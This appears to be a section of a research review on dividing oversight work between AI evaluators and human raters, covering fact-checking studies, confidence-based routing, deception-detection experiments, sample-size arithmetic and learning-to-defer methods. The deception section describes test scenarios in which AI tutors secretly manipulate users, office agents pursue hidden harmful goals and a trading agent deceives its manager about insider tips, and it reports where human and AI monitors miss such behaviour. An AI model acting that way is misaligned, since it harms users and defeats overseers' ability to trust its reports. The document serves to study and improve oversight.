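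Other researchers now set the confidence threshold using separate cases with known answers. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the user chooses a maximum error rate for the verdicts accepted from the AI, and the labelled cases determine a threshold that very probably keeps errors below that rate. If the AI is unsure, it searches the web, and if it is still unsure, it flags the case for a person. Nobody reviewed the flagged cases in the study, so it is unknown whether people would have done better on them than the AI. A simpler approach is to take the AI's confidence at face value, for instance by accepting every verdict with confidence above 85% to get 85% agreement with people, but *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) finds this unreliable.

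Some tasks don't suit a simple confidence threshold. According to *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), higher confidence no longer reliably means a lower risk of error when an AI picks the best of many answers instead of the better of two. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on prose with no reference text, every AI judge tested was close to guessing yet confident.

### Showing people evidence without a verdict

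The AI may still be able to help people with the hardest cases, which it leaves to them. Jain and colleagues divided a new round of raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without assistance, and each of the others saw a different part of the AI's output, ranging from its search results alone to its quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence together. One of these nine groups saw a "debate", in which the AI argued both that the sentence was accurate and that it wasn't.

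The table shows the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other figures.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

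Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict gained about 15 points when the AI was right but lost about 16 when it was wrong. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so the average effect was

0.605 × 14.7 − 0.395 × 16.5 ≈ 2.4 points

which is too small to distinguish from chance. The search results and quotes alone helped less when the AI was right, but raters did no worse with them when it was wrong, so the overall gain was 6 points.

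A quote can be accurate and relevant even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. People who see only the quotes have to work out what they imply, because there is no verdict they can accept without reading the quotes. Jain and colleagues point out that they counted the AI as wrong whenever its verdict was wrong, although the evidence it found may have been sound.

Which kind of help is better depends on how often the AI is right. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, the reasoning and verdict help more than the quotes alone when

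14.7*a* − 16.5(1 − *a*) > 8.0*a* + 2.5(1 − *a*)

which means when *a* is above about 74%. This assumes that the effects on easier sentences are the same, which they may not be, but Jain and colleagues did find that some fuller forms of assistance beat the quotes at higher confidence. The AI alone was better still on those sentences, so there was no reason to give them to people. An organisation that tests assistance on an ordinary mix of cases could therefore choose the wrong kind for the cases that people will actually judge.

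Search results alone made little difference (68.7%), and the debate did not help either (64.9%). The debate was twice as long as the next longest form, and raters may have stopped reading it. The AI also had not been trained to argue both sides, so this result is weak evidence against debate in general.

The evidence for quotes is weaker than it looks in the table. Their overall benefit has a p-value of 0.023, but the study compared nine kinds of assistance with the unassisted group. A standard correction for nine comparisons would require a p-value below 0.006. Quotes also weren't significantly better than most of the other kinds of assistance. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. With this bonus, raters who had quotes scored 72.4% and unassisted raters 68.9%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The bonus didn't stop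 people from following wrong verdicts.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) ran the closest independent experiment in *Show me the evidence*. Each of 208 people saw eight claims with an AI's verdict and its stated certainty, and could open two evidence documents. They chose between using the verdict and doing more research. People used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and adding a written explanation did not significantly change either figure.

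Everyone in the experiment saw a verdict, so that result can't show whether hiding the verdict helps, and it doesn't contradict Jain and colleagues. It does support the idea that people rely on the AI's reasoning instead of checking the evidence themselves. Of the people who had no explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55–57% of those who had one.

Other ways of suggesting an answer may do more damage. On one set of factual questions, Shi and colleagues found that raters who saw three candidate answers with reasons were 26.3 points less accurate than unassisted raters. However, the AI that produced those candidates could not search the web, so it had no retrieved evidence to offer.

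### What changed when raters had practised

Jain and colleagues next collected enough ratings from people who saw search results and quotes to take a majority vote. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and the majority was right on 84.5%. Using the majority verdicts below the threshold raised the accuracy of the human-AI combination to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% with unassisted raters and 87.7% for the AI alone.

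Practice, rather than the quotes, may explain some or all of the two extra points. The unassisted ratings came from the first round, whereas the later experiment was open to people who had already taken part, so some of them had practised. A third round compared four groups of more experienced raters, with about 470 people in each.

| Whose answers replaced the AI's at 0.62 or lower | Accuracy of the combination |
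|---|---|
| First round: unassisted | 89.3% |
| Second round: search results and quotes | 91.3% |
| Third round: unassisted | 90.3% |
| Third round: search results and quotes | 90.5% |
| Third round: the same plus reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Third round: the same plus reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences in the third round, up from 75.1% in the first. Quotes now gave the combination no clear benefit, adding only 0.2 points. The fullest assistance made individuals less accurate. On the 280 sentences, those who saw everything, including the AI's confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for those who saw nothing (*p* = 0.004). Combining their answers with the AI's still beat the AI alone, but the combination would have done better if the raters had never seen the AI's output.

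The rounds are not strictly comparable, because the third used only 3.6 ratings per sentence and a vote based on fewer ratings is less reliable. Jain and colleagues also did not assign practice at random. Some raters had done fact-checking for other teams, and less able ones may have dropped out between rounds. But these differences can't explain why quotes added so little in the third round, because unassisted and assisted raters in that round worked under the same conditions.

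The third round is partly reassuring for anyone who wants a fixed list of cases to give to people. The best threshold hardly moved. It was between 0.62 and 0.72 for every kind of assistance tested, so people remained useful on roughly the same sentences. However, how much they added there and what help they needed did change. The combined score implies that the unassisted majority was right on about 78% of the 280 sentences in the third round, up from 71% in the first. Every form of assistance made raters take longer, so an organisation that had adopted the quotes after the second round would by then have been getting slower ratings for little benefit.

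### Errors in the reference answers

As with the chest X-rays, the reference answers came from people, so any mistake that the trained raters and the Prolific raters shared counted in favour of the Prolific raters. Correcting one such label would take one correct answer from them and give one to the AI, narrowing the gap by two. About 15 such errors among the 280 sentences, or 5%, would erase their 30-sentence lead in the first round. Jain and colleagues checked some of the labels by hand and found them very accurate, but they don't report an error rate for the low-confidence sentences, which are probably the hardest to label.

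The study also counted it as an error when people answered that they couldn't assess a sentence confidently. This scoring rule put them at a disadvantage because the AI always gave a verdict.

Even specialists can be unreliable fact-checkers. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. The claims included a hidden set with known answers, most of which contained a deliberately inserted error, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of this set correctly. AI systems then challenged some of the verdicts with evidence and reasons, and the specialists decided whether to change them. After four rounds, the specialists were right on 90.9% of the hidden claims.

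Unlike the raters in Jain and colleagues' study, those specialists improved after seeing the AI's verdicts and reasoning. They knew the field, had already formed their own view and had to compare two sets of reasons. They also had several chances to reconsider, so the AI's arguments may not account for all of the improvement. It may therefore be better to hide the verdict from non-specialists seeing a sentence for the first time, but not from experts reviewing a dispute.

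### Newer fact-checkers leave less for people to correct

AI fact-checkers have improved a good deal since Jain and colleagues first wrote about this approach in December 2024. Their rater drew on the design of SAFE, an automatic fact-checker from 2024. Huang and colleagues' newer system was 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE on claims from research reports.

Non-specialists can now add very little to AI's accuracy on short factual questions. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly, while the human majority answered 81.7% correctly. Even a perfect router could have improved on the model by at most 1.7 points. People might correct more errors on FACTS Search, whose questions require looking things up on the web, since the model scored 86.7% there, although the human majority scored 69.4%.

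Like the score bands in breast screening, a threshold of 0.62 applies only to one AI system and one group of raters. If a newer fact-checker is right on 80% of the sentences below the threshold, raters who are right on 71% of those sentences would add nine errors for every hundred they took over, even though the same raters improved the older system's results.

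## Judging AI behaviour: deception, unsafe plans and cultural questions

Newer fact-checkers leave people few errors to correct, but overseeing an AI system also means judging whether a chatbot is misleading its user, whether a robot should carry out an instruction, or which of two replies a user would prefer. People have a lifetime of practice at spotting lies and sensing danger, so they might keep an advantage on these questions after losing it on facts. Two studies from 2026, which share several researchers, tested this. Xu and colleagues looked for patterns in where people outperform AI, and Shi and colleagues then checked whether those patterns held on other material.

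### A small opportunity, almost all of it missed

Xu and colleagues collected 1,886 questions from nine existing tests of specialist knowledge, fact-finding, reading, reasoning and deception detection. For each question, they took GPT-5-mini's most common answer from 20 attempts and the majority answer from three to five people recruited online. They compared people with AI on the 952 questions left after removing those used to set the thresholds and all of SimpleQA Verified, which the model had almost solved.

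| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 390 | 85 |
| **People wrong** | 266 | 211 |

The AI was right on 68.9% of the questions and people on 49.9%. On 8.9% of the questions, people were right and the AI was wrong, so an oracle router, which picks whichever of the two is right, would have scored 77.8%. The best real router beat the AI by only 0.4 points, or four questions, which could easily be luck. If the true gain were that small, a study of this size would have had only a 5.4% chance of detecting it, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gain.

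The routers relied on the AI's confidence, so they sent people only 9 of the 85 questions that only people got right. The AI's average confidence was 0.81 on questions both got right, 0.77 on those only the AI got right, 0.65 on those only people got right and 0.52 on those both got wrong. The AI was least confident on questions that people also got wrong. Even the best confidence threshold, chosen with hindsight, would have gained only 0.6 points.

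### Telling when an AI is deceiving someone

Deception made up 19% of the test questions but a third of the opportunity (28 of the 85). The questions came from three sources. In one, an AI tutor secretly tried to get its user to do something unsafe. In another, an assistant defended false answers to quiz questions. The third had records of AI agents doing office work, where some agents also pursued a hidden harmful goal. People and the AI had to say whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious.

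Xu and colleagues tested 19 measures of the AI's confidence and 20 rescaled versions. The best had an AUROC of 0.81 on 191 questions from across the collection, but on the deception cases all of them were close to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

When the researchers read the cases on which people and the AI disagreed, the two seemed to catch different kinds of problems. In the tutoring conversations, people caught social manipulation, such as coaxing out someone's contact details, while the AI caught technical threats, such as suspicious links. In the office records, people noticed behaviour that resembled everyday fraud, and the AI noticed actions that didn't match the instructions.

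These patterns rest on few cases. The reported accuracies imply that people alone were right on 7 of the tutoring conversations and the AI alone on 6. For the office records, people alone were right on 14 and the AI alone on 24. The patterns would also be hard to use for routing, because a router would have to flag possible social manipulation before sending those conversations to people, and detecting it is most of what people are there to do.

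Another difficulty is that the reference answers for the office records counted an agent as deceptive only if it completed its hidden task. An agent that tried and failed counted as innocent, and anyone who flagged the attempt was marked wrong. This may help explain why people scored only 42% on these records and the AI 58%, when answering "suspicious" every time would have scored about 67% on the full set. Shi and colleagues examined one record on which people seemed to have been misled by the AI, and found that the agent had done what the AI accused it of.

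### Similar scores, different mistakes

Shi and colleagues used 3,957 questions from eight datasets and collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people. The tasks included judging whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a task, which of two replies a user had preferred, and which statements about a culture were true. Three people answered each question without assistance, and the researchers used their most common answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each answered every question five times.

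People scored 62.5% and Sonnet 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. An oracle router, which always picks the correct answer if either gives one, would therefore have scored 78.0%, or 76.6% with Gemini in place of Sonnet. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, even though they were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall.

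The opportunity, 12.7%, was larger than in the study by Xu and colleagues, partly because the researchers chose tasks that are still hard for AI. They required a screening model to score below 70% and excluded two tests on which it scored about 96%, so the 12.7% does not describe oversight work in general. The researchers also accepted datasets in which up to 10% of the reference answers might be wrong, which is a lot compared with 12.7%.

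### Where people did better than Sonnet, and where they did worse

Shi and colleagues searched the cases where people and Sonnet disagreed for kinds of case that one side judged better. The table shows how many cases only people got right and how many only Sonnet got right.

| Kind of case | Only people right | Only Sonnet right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot task that was unsafe | 48 | 2 |
| Robot task that was safe | 1 | 15 |
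| Trading report that was not deceptive | 31 | 2 |
| Trading report that was deceptive | 0 | 4 |
| Two nearly identical replies | 42 | 25 |
| Other pairs of replies | 28 | 75 |
| Cultural question, Sonnet marked several answers true | 96 | 23 |
| Cultural question, Sonnet marked exactly one answer true | 20 | 133 |

The table covers robot tasks that name specific objects and actions, but leaves out the longest ones. In the trading reports, an AI agent that had received insider tips explained a share purchase to its manager, and the question was whether the explanation was deceptive.

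The first four rows sort cases by whether a robot task is unsafe or a report deceptive. Nobody knows this beforehand, so the rows don't yet describe niches. The same cases can instead be sorted by Sonnet's verdict, which a router would have. When Sonnet accepted a robot task and people refused it, people were right 48 times out of 63. When Sonnet called a trading report deceptive and people disagreed, people were right 31 times out of 35. These counts suggest having people check the robot tasks that Sonnet accepts and the trading reports that it calls deceptive.

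The robot result may reflect caution more than insight. People refused many unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, but they also refused 15 safe ones, while Sonnet wrongly refused only one safe task that people accepted. Instructing Sonnet to refuse more readily might have caught some of the 48 without human help, though it would also have blocked more safe tasks. Gemini was less permissive, and people were right in only 20 of the 34 cases where they refused a task it accepted. Only 11 people gave all the unassisted verdicts on the robot tasks, about 175 each, so a few cautious people could account for much of the difference.

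The trading reports show that Sonnet made many false accusations, not that people are better at detecting deception. In the rest of that dataset, which covers other kinds of deceptive message, the published accuracies imply that Sonnet alone was right about 48 times and people alone about 24 times. Overall, both scored just under 47% on a yes-or-no question. People's advantage is therefore limited to one kind of report.

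The evidence for the nearly identical replies is the weakest of the four. The reference answer was the preference of the user in the conversation, but the judges didn't see the earlier messages. People scored 46% and Sonnet 53%, when guessing between the two replies would score 50%. A split of 42 to 25 would arise by chance about one time in twenty, and the researchers found it by searching many possible patterns.

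The cultural questions gave the largest gain. Each question listed four possible answers, and the judge had to mark each one true or false. Using people's judgments whenever Sonnet marked several answers true would have corrected 96 errors and introduced 23. Accuracy would have risen from 72.8% to 78.7%, while the best router the researchers tested with Sonnet reached 74.3%. The same rule would have raised Gemini's accuracy from 67.0% to 79.2%.

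This advantage probably has little to do with culture. Exactly one answer was true in 1,141 of the 1,227 questions, and people may have expected that, as in an ordinary quiz. A developer could tell the AI that there is usually one true answer, or make it choose the most likely one, and might get much of the gain without paying anyone. Such a fix is worth trying before assigning a set of AI errors to people.

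### Why unanimous wrong answers defeat confidence routing

Shi and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a confidence score, a way of rescaling it and a pairing of people with AI. For each configuration, they reported whichever routing rule did best on the test questions, which overstates how well routing works. Even so, routing was on average 0.3 points worse than using only the people or only the AI, whichever was better.

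That comparison is demanding because an organisation may not know which source is better on each kind of task. Across all 3,163 test questions, a simple router scored 67.9%, against 67.0% for Sonnet. The oracle router scored 79.1%, so the simple router achieved less than a tenth of the possible gain over Sonnet.

That router measured the AI's confidence by how often its repeated answers agreed, as Jain and colleagues did, and measured people's confidence the same way. If four of Sonnet's five answers matched and all three people agreed, the router used the people's answer. But if all five of Sonnet's answers matched, the people could at best tie, and the router used the AI's answer in a tie.

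On the unsafe robot tasks, the models' unanimous wrong answers prevented 39 corrections of Sonnet's errors and 18 of Gemini's. Resolving ties in favour of people would recover these corrections, but it would also replace Sonnet's answer with a wrong one in every case where Sonnet was unanimously right and people were unanimously wrong.

A threshold on the AI's confidence alone has the same weakness. The threshold fitted for Gemini sent only 54 of the 3,163 questions to people and captured 15 of the 418 available corrections. Another router, which used both people's and Gemini's confidence to predict who would be right, never chose people over Gemini.

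Disagreement among Sonnet's answers wasn't a reliable sign that people would do better. When no more than three of its five answers matched, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 33 cultural questions, while the reverse was true on 17. On reasoning puzzles with the same level of disagreement, only the people were right on 11 and only Sonnet on 17. People could also agree on a wrong answer. The router wrongly replaced Sonnet's answer on six puzzles, and five of those had gone to two people who both answered "unknown" throughout.

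A confidence score based on more than the final answers may do better than agreement between answers. Shi and colleagues trained a small addition to Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, to predict whether the model's answer was correct, using the question, the reasoning and the answer. They tested it on the questions collected by Xu and colleagues. On the office records, where Qwen gave five identical answers in 62% of cases, agreement had an AUROC of 0.56 and the trained score 0.67. The trained score is still far from reliable, but the improvement shows that the reasoning contained some sign of error that agreement missed.

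### Written rules that did not carry over

If confidence can't find the cases that people judge better, a description of those cases might. Shi and colleagues turned the patterns from the study by Xu and colleagues into written instructions for a router. It was to send questions to the AI unless they clearly matched one of five descriptions:

- facts about named people, places or works that anyone could look up
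- suspicious behaviour involving social manipulation
- warning signs familiar from everyday fraud
- slow, mechanical tasks such as counting characters
- judgments that depend on shared culture, such as what people find funny

GPT-5.4-mini acted as a router, reading each question and deciding whether a human or the AI should answer it. It also supplied the AI's answers, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for Sonnet and Gemini. Averaged over the eight datasets, the router scored 1.1 points below the AI alone, and a second version with eight worked examples scored 1.2 points below. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, but both versions scored about 15 points below the oracle.

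| Dataset | Router compared with AI alone | Router compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive messages | +4.6 | −7.0 |
| Cultural questions | −6.9 | +0.6 |
| Web searches | −4.2 | +0.4 |

The figures are percentage points for the version without examples. On cultural questions and web searches, the router scored almost the same as people alone because it sent them nearly everything, including 98% of the web searches, even though GPT-5.4-mini was more accurate than people on both datasets. On deceptive messages, people were nearly 12 points more accurate than GPT-5.4-mini, so sending them all the messages would have been more accurate than using the router.

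The rule for web searches also differed from the finding it was based on. Xu and colleagues had found that people did better on simple look-ups and that the AI did better on questions that chained several facts together. The rule sent people chained questions too, as long as each step was an easy search. The rule's failure is therefore weak evidence against that finding.

Other rules were too vague to apply consistently. Adding the worked examples changed the router's choice on 20 of 54 logic puzzles. In one version it described them as mechanical tasks and sent them to people, and in the other it described them as formal reasoning and sent them to the AI. With Sonnet's answers, the changes corrected five routing errors and introduced five new ones.

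The studies also used different people and a different AI. On the office records, people were 42% accurate on the part that Xu and colleagues used for testing and about 61% accurate in the later study, which covered as many records as Xu and colleagues' full set. The AI under test scored 58% when it was GPT-5-mini and 69% when it was Sonnet. As with the threshold for fact-checking, a rule that suits one group of people and one model may not suit others.

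The patterns in the table of disagreements with Sonnet need the same caution as the earlier ones. They also come from a search through one set of results, and nobody has tested them as routing rules on new questions. The rule for cultural questions is more promising than most because it worked with two models and relies on the number of answers the AI marked true, which a program can count.

A router can also learn from past results without written rules. Shi and colleagues trained one on Qwen's internal representations of 794 questions, taken before Qwen answered, and on records of whether people and Qwen had been right. On the reasoning dataset, the router sent people all 31 questions about what a pronoun referred to and gave Qwen 34 of 54 logic puzzles. It got 105 of the 238 questions right, compared with 96 for Qwen and 95 for people, but it did not beat the better source on any of the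 five question types. It had learned which types to send to people and which to Qwen, and a table of past scores would have shown the same thing.

### What the AI's suggestions did to people's corrections

Both studies also tested whether AI assistance would make people better judges. Shi and colleagues gave one group up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. They randomised the order and hid Sonnet's confidence so that people wouldn't just pick the answer it rated highest. For another group, Gemini divided each question into smaller ones, answered those where its confidence was high and left the rest to the person.

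| | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's possible answers: all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Sonnet's possible answers: questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini's smaller questions: all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Gemini's smaller questions: questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

People's overall accuracy hardly changed because they did better where the AI was right. On questions that Sonnet answered correctly, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points. Since Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, the overall effect was

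0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8 points

People's improvement on those questions doesn't help a router, because Sonnet already answers them correctly. Meanwhile, the opportunity fell from 12.7% of all questions to about 7%, and the oracle's score fell from 78% to about 72%.

People still chose Sonnet's top answer when they weren't told which one it was. When that answer was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of the people who picked a listed answer chose the right one on deceptive messages, and 16% did on pairs of replies. In one conversation, a chatbot gave an answer that assumed its user was male, then told the user it had no information about their gender. All three unassisted people called this deceptive, which was the reference answer. Sonnet's top answer was that the chatbot had truthfully said it didn't know, and two of the three people who saw the list agreed.

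Gemini often left people little to do because it answered its own smaller questions. On the cultural questions, it filled in 96% of these answers, and in most sessions it filled in all of them. People judged robot tasks less accurately with either kind of assistance. On detailed plans that were unsafe, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's answers and to 84.9% with Gemini's questions.

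Xu and colleagues had found a milder version of the same problem when they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to 122 questions it was unsure about. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's first choice was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. People who were helped by having questions divided into smaller ones got all 17 deception cases wrong, although they had been right on most of the tutoring and quiz conversations without this help. The AI had broken up the topic of the conversation instead of the task. It turned one manipulative conversation about gardening into ten questions on matters such as weeds and cats, none of them about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

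Shi and colleagues responded by making the AI explain how each smaller question related to the original one. With this version, people scored 48.0% on the test set of deceptive messages, compared with 46.9% unassisted. The change seems to have prevented the complete failure, but it didn't make the method useful for detecting deception.

The comparisons between assisted and unassisted people are less reliable than those between people and AI. Shi and colleagues ran each arrangement as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random, so some of the differences may reflect who took part. Their software also initially discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers to cultural questions because of how people had typed them, but almost none from the group given Gemini's smaller questions. Correcting this removed most of that group's apparent advantage. Still, the drop in corrections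 is large and appeared with two AI models and two kinds of assistance. It also fits what Jain and colleagues found when they showed fact-checkers the AI's verdict.

### Human strengths that newer models have not matched

GPT-5-mini, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are all weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may no longer make some of the errors that people corrected. But the people in both studies were not specialists. An experienced fraud investigator or robotics engineer might find errors that they missed, though neither study can show how many.

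The human advantage in everyday text-based reasoning has shrunk. SimpleBench consists of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about physical situations, social behaviour and trick wording. Nine people without special knowledge averaged 83.7%. The benchmark's website used to state that these participants outperformed every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but that claim is now crossed out.

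People have kept their advantage in visual perception for longer. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Of all wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception questions than with questions about text and symbols.

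*HumanSightBench* (2026) found a larger gap. The best of eight models correctly answered only 65.6% of 2,876 visual questions that people had been able to solve, even with three attempts at each. Both tests exaggerate the human advantage, because *HumanSightBench* left out questions that people could not solve, and Kelly and colleagues built their test around questions that at least one model had got wrong. The tests show what kind of error remains, but not how often an AI evaluator would make it in ordinary work.

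These results still suggest a niche for human overseers in verdicts that depend on counting objects or reading fine details in an image, which are easy to recognise in advance. Xu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues used text, so they could not have found this niche. An organisation whose AI evaluator judges photographs or screenshots could compare a sample of such verdicts with people's before deciding whether to send them all to a person.

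The evidence that people are more consistent than AI is weaker. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into families of four close variants and counted a family as solved only if the model succeeded consistently. By this measure, the five best models averaged 85.8%. The highest score was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

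A stricter count should produce a lower score. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors that fall at random, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). By the same arithmetic, a person who is right 95% of the time would get four in a row right about 81% of the time, less often than the best models. People who are tired or bored by easy questions might do worse.

Inconsistent errors also need less human attention than consistent ones. Each of the five best models got at least one right answer in every family, so asking the same question in several slightly different forms would often reveal a problem. This method would not have revealed the unsafe robot tasks that Sonnet accepted five times out of five. To find such errors, someone has to compare the AI's confident answers with independent human ones, at least on a sample.

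## How to send limited human time where it helps

Comparing an AI evaluator's answers with independent human ones reveals its confident mistakes, and it also shows which cases to give to people. The steps are much the same for mammograms, posts and code changes:

1. Draw a random sample of cases, have people and the AI judge each one separately, and obtain reference answers.
2. List classes of cases on which people might do better. A program or a clerk must be able to recognise each class before anyone knows the answer.
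3. Estimate the net gain in each class.
4. Test the most promising classes again on fresh cases.
5. Send new cases in the confirmed classes to people, starting where an hour of human time does the most good.
6. Keep checking a random sample of all cases, including those the AI decides alone.

The people in the first step should be the ones who will do the work later. They must not see the AI's answers, because Shi and colleagues found that people corrected fewer of the AI's errors after seeing its answers. Useful classes of cases often depend on something simple, such as the type of diagnosis, the language of a post or the AI's own verdict.

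Reference answers are often the most expensive part, but they aren't needed when the person and the AI give the same answer, because those cases don't affect the net gain. Specialists therefore have to settle only the cases where the two differ, preferably without knowing which answer came from the AI. They should also check a few of the cases where the two agree, so the organisation can learn how many errors people and the AI share.

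### How many cases the measurement takes

Score each case +1 if only the person is right, −1 if only the AI is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the net gain Δ. If ψ is the share of cases on which exactly one of them is right, the variance of a single score is ψ − Δ², or simply ψ if there is no gain. The usual two-sided test at the 5% level requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass it 80% of the time, the true gain has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that. The number of cases needed is therefore about

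*n* = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − Δ²))² / Δ²

If only the person or only the AI is right on 20% of cases, detecting a net gain of 4 points from using the person requires about 980 cases. Only about 196 of them would help show who is more accurate, with the person right on about 118 and the AI on about 78.

| Net gain | Exactly one is right on 10% of cases | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,920 | 5,880 |
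| 4 points | 490 | 980 | 1,470 |
| 8 points | 120 | 240 | 370 |

Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. At five minutes per case, one reviewer needs 82 hours for the 980 cases that a 4-point gain requires, and 327 hours for the 3,920 cases that a 2-point gain requires. All of these cases must come from the class in question, so a sample large enough overall may be far too small for any one class. In an example in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a comparison of two language models had about a 25% chance of detecting a small improvement with 500 cases, and nearly 80% with 2,000.

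A smaller gain can be better evidence than a larger one if the two sides being compared seldom give different answers. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of AI systems that answer questions about videos, describes two changes tested on the same number of questions. The change that raised accuracy by 3.0 points and altered few answers was better supported than the one that raised it by 3.5 points but altered many.

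Nobody knows ψ before the work starts. Schepers, Brannath and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test*, address the same problem in a trial of surgery for childhood glaucoma. Partway through, they count the pairs in which one treatment succeeded and the other failed, without looking at which one succeeded, and then recalculate how many patients they need. The count doesn't show which treatment is ahead, so using it doesn't raise the risk of a false positive. In their simulations, the chance of detecting a real difference stayed between 83% and 86%, even when the true share of such pairs differed from the planned one. On yes-or-no questions, an organisation can do the same with human and AI verdicts before it has any reference answers, because exactly one verdict is right whenever the two differ.

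### Why the best of many classes looks better than it is

Suppose an analyst tests 20 classes of 200 cases each, people have no real advantage over the AI in any class, and exactly one of the two is right on 20% of cases. Each estimate of people's net gain over the AI then has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. By luck alone, the best of the 20 classes will show a net gain of about 5.9 points on average, and there is a 40% chance that at least one class will show a statistically significant advantage for people.

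Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) explains that the exaggeration is worst when many candidates are close to the top. Its correction widens the margin of error around the winner's result by a lot if the winner has close rivals and hardly at all if it stands out. Such corrections may not remove all of the exaggeration. The one in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026), for patient groups that researchers found by searching trial data, removes most of it.

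Testing the winning class on fresh cases is simpler, because the luck that made it look good in the first sample doesn't carry over to the second. In the example, the expected gain on fresh cases is zero. But cases set aside for the second test can't help with the search, so the analyst may pick a slightly worse class. Later cases are better for this test than a random half of the old ones, because they also show whether the advantage lasts.

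### Learning to defer

A table of net gains treats every case in a class alike. *Learning to defer* means training a program to decide case by case who should judge. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, set out the objective. Let *s* be 1 if the program passes a case to the person and 0 if the AI decides. The program should minimise the total, over all cases, of

(1 − *s*) × loss from the AI's answer + *s* × loss from the person's answer

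plus, if wanted, a fixed charge for each case passed on. An older approach replaces the person's loss with a constant, which leads to a cut-off on the AI's confidence. Madras and colleagues prove that the two objectives are equivalent if the person's loss really is the same on every case.

Sending a human the cases where an AI is least confident may not send them the cases where they do better than the AI. Madras and colleagues give the example of an AI that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. A confidence threshold would pass these cases to a doctor, who may be even worse at recognising them. Suppose the AI is right on 60% of these cases and the doctor on 50%, while on another type of case the AI is right 85% of the time and the doctor 95%. If the AI's confidence matches its accuracy, passing on cases below 70% confidence sends the doctor only the melanomas, where the doctor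 does worse. Raising the threshold to 90% adds the other cases but keeps the melanomas. No threshold sends the doctor only the cases where the doctor is better.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that the most accurate rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the AI's best answer. To learn this rule, they add "defer" to the list of answers that the AI can give. If *q* is the probability that the AI assigns to each option, the training penalty for a case with the right answer *y* is

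−log *q*(*y*) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log *q*(defer)

Putting probability on the right answer always reduces the penalty, and putting it on "defer" also does when the expert was right. For a group of similar cases in which answer *y* is correct with probability η(*y*) and the expert is right with probability *e*, the penalty is lowest when *q*(*y*) = η(*y*)/(1 + *e*) and *q*(defer) = *e*/(1 + *e*). The denominators are the same, so "defer" gets the highest probability exactly when *e* is larger than every η(*y*).

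This method trains the AI and the referral rule together, so an AI of limited capacity can concentrate on cases the expert finds hard. Mozannar and Sontag compared it with a strong alternative that estimates the AI's and the expert's chances of being right separately and picks the higher. On a standard image-sorting task, their method was about one percentage point more accurate on average. With only 2,000 training images, the gap was nearly eight points (70.1% against 62.3%). On a set of tweets, the two did about equally well. Most of the experts were simulated, so we can learn little from these results about how predictable real reviewers are.

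The classifier also wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, by 23 percentage points. The simulated expert's gap was only 3 points, but combining the two by comparing their confidence widened the gap to 45. An organisation should therefore measure errors by group for the combined system, even if its reviewers are fair.

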